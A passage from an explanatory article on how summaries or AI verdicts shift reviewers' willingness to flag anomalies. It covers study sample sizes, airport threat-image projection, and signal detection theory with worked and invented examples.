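People who read the summary first and people who read it last end up with the same information, so any difference in their answers comes from the order. Comparing the three summaries shows whether a mention helps more than an omission hurts. Readers who get the summary last should answer both before and after reading it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

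The design has seven groups, one with raw data alone and three for each reading order. Each group needs about 80 readings of cases with an anomaly to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of anomalies caught from 80% to 60%. That makes 560 readings, or 20 each for 28 people, plus as many readings of normal cases. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would require about 290 readings of anomaly cases per group. Readings by the same person tend to be alike, so the numbers needed would be somewhat higher.

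### The airport precedent

Airports have planted test items in this way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer reports the weapon, then gives the officer feedback. Real weapons are so rare that officers become less inclined to report anything, and the planted ones partly counteract this. At many airports, European Union rules require officers who catch too few planted weapons to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

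The method depends on realism, because if officers learn to spot the fakes, their scores are a poor measure of how well they detect real weapons. Fifty-one officers rated 600 such images from one airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A planted nursing note should therefore have the style, abbreviations and timing of a real one, and a few nurses should first try to pick it out.

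Airports can plant test items in live work because the system can reveal the fake straight away. A false note in a real patient's record could lead to a needless scan or a wrong drug, so hospitals should use copies of records. A security team could plant harmless test alerts in its live queue, as long as someone can identify them before anybody shuts down a server. In both settings, frequent test items make people more alert than they would be on an ordinary day.

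### Missing an anomaly or hesitating to report it

Airports judge their officers by the hit rate, the share of planted items they report. The hit rate alone can't show whether a person has trouble telling a weapon from a hairdryer or just hesitates to stop the belt. Signal detection theory separates the two by also using the false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases a person reports.

In the theory, every case gives the operator some strength of evidence that something is wrong. Anomalies give stronger evidence on average, but the two sets of cases overlap, and the operator reports any case above a personal threshold. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the operator:

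d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. A higher value means the operator is better at telling anomalies from normal cases. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher value means the operator needs stronger evidence before reporting an anomaly.

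Here is an invented result:

| | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a summary | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With a summary | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

For the first row, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. With the summary, staff find far fewer anomalies, mostly because their criterion (c) has shifted and they need more evidence before they report one. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the cases apart, has hardly fallen.

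Because the staff's criterion rose, the manager should make it easier to report a weak suspicion, for example by telling nurses that "recovering well" is no reason to hold back and that nobody will blame them for a needless call. If staff returned to their old criterion of 0.22 with a sensitivity of 1.90, they would catch about 77% of anomalies, with a 12% false-alarm rate. If sensitivity had collapsed instead, staff would need better information, such as a field for conflicting facts or a second reader.

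Whether to do this depends on how bad a missed anomaly is compared with a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients, ten of whom have an anomaly, staff with the summary miss two more anomalies but raise about 50 fewer false alarms, or about 25 fewer for each extra miss. If missing a clot is worse than 25 needless calls to a doctor, the higher criterion does more harm than good.

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts given a "non-malicious" verdict caught 54% of malicious emails instead of 83%, and wrongly reported 14% of harmless ones instead of 35%. Sensitivity fell only from 1.34 to 1.18, while the criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.49. These are rough values from pooled results, but they suggest that the verdicts mainly made analysts less willing to raise an alarm.

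However, a higher criterion doesn't always mean that staff are more reluctant to report. Suppose that the summary leads them to skip the raw log in a quarter of cases and report nothing in those, but they work as before in the rest. They would catch 60% of anomalies with 7.5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59. The calculated criterion would rise sharply although nobody had become more hesitant. Encouraging these nurses to report weak suspicions would achieve little, because when they skip the log they don't see the entry that should make them suspicious. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only if they record who opened the log and what those people noticed.
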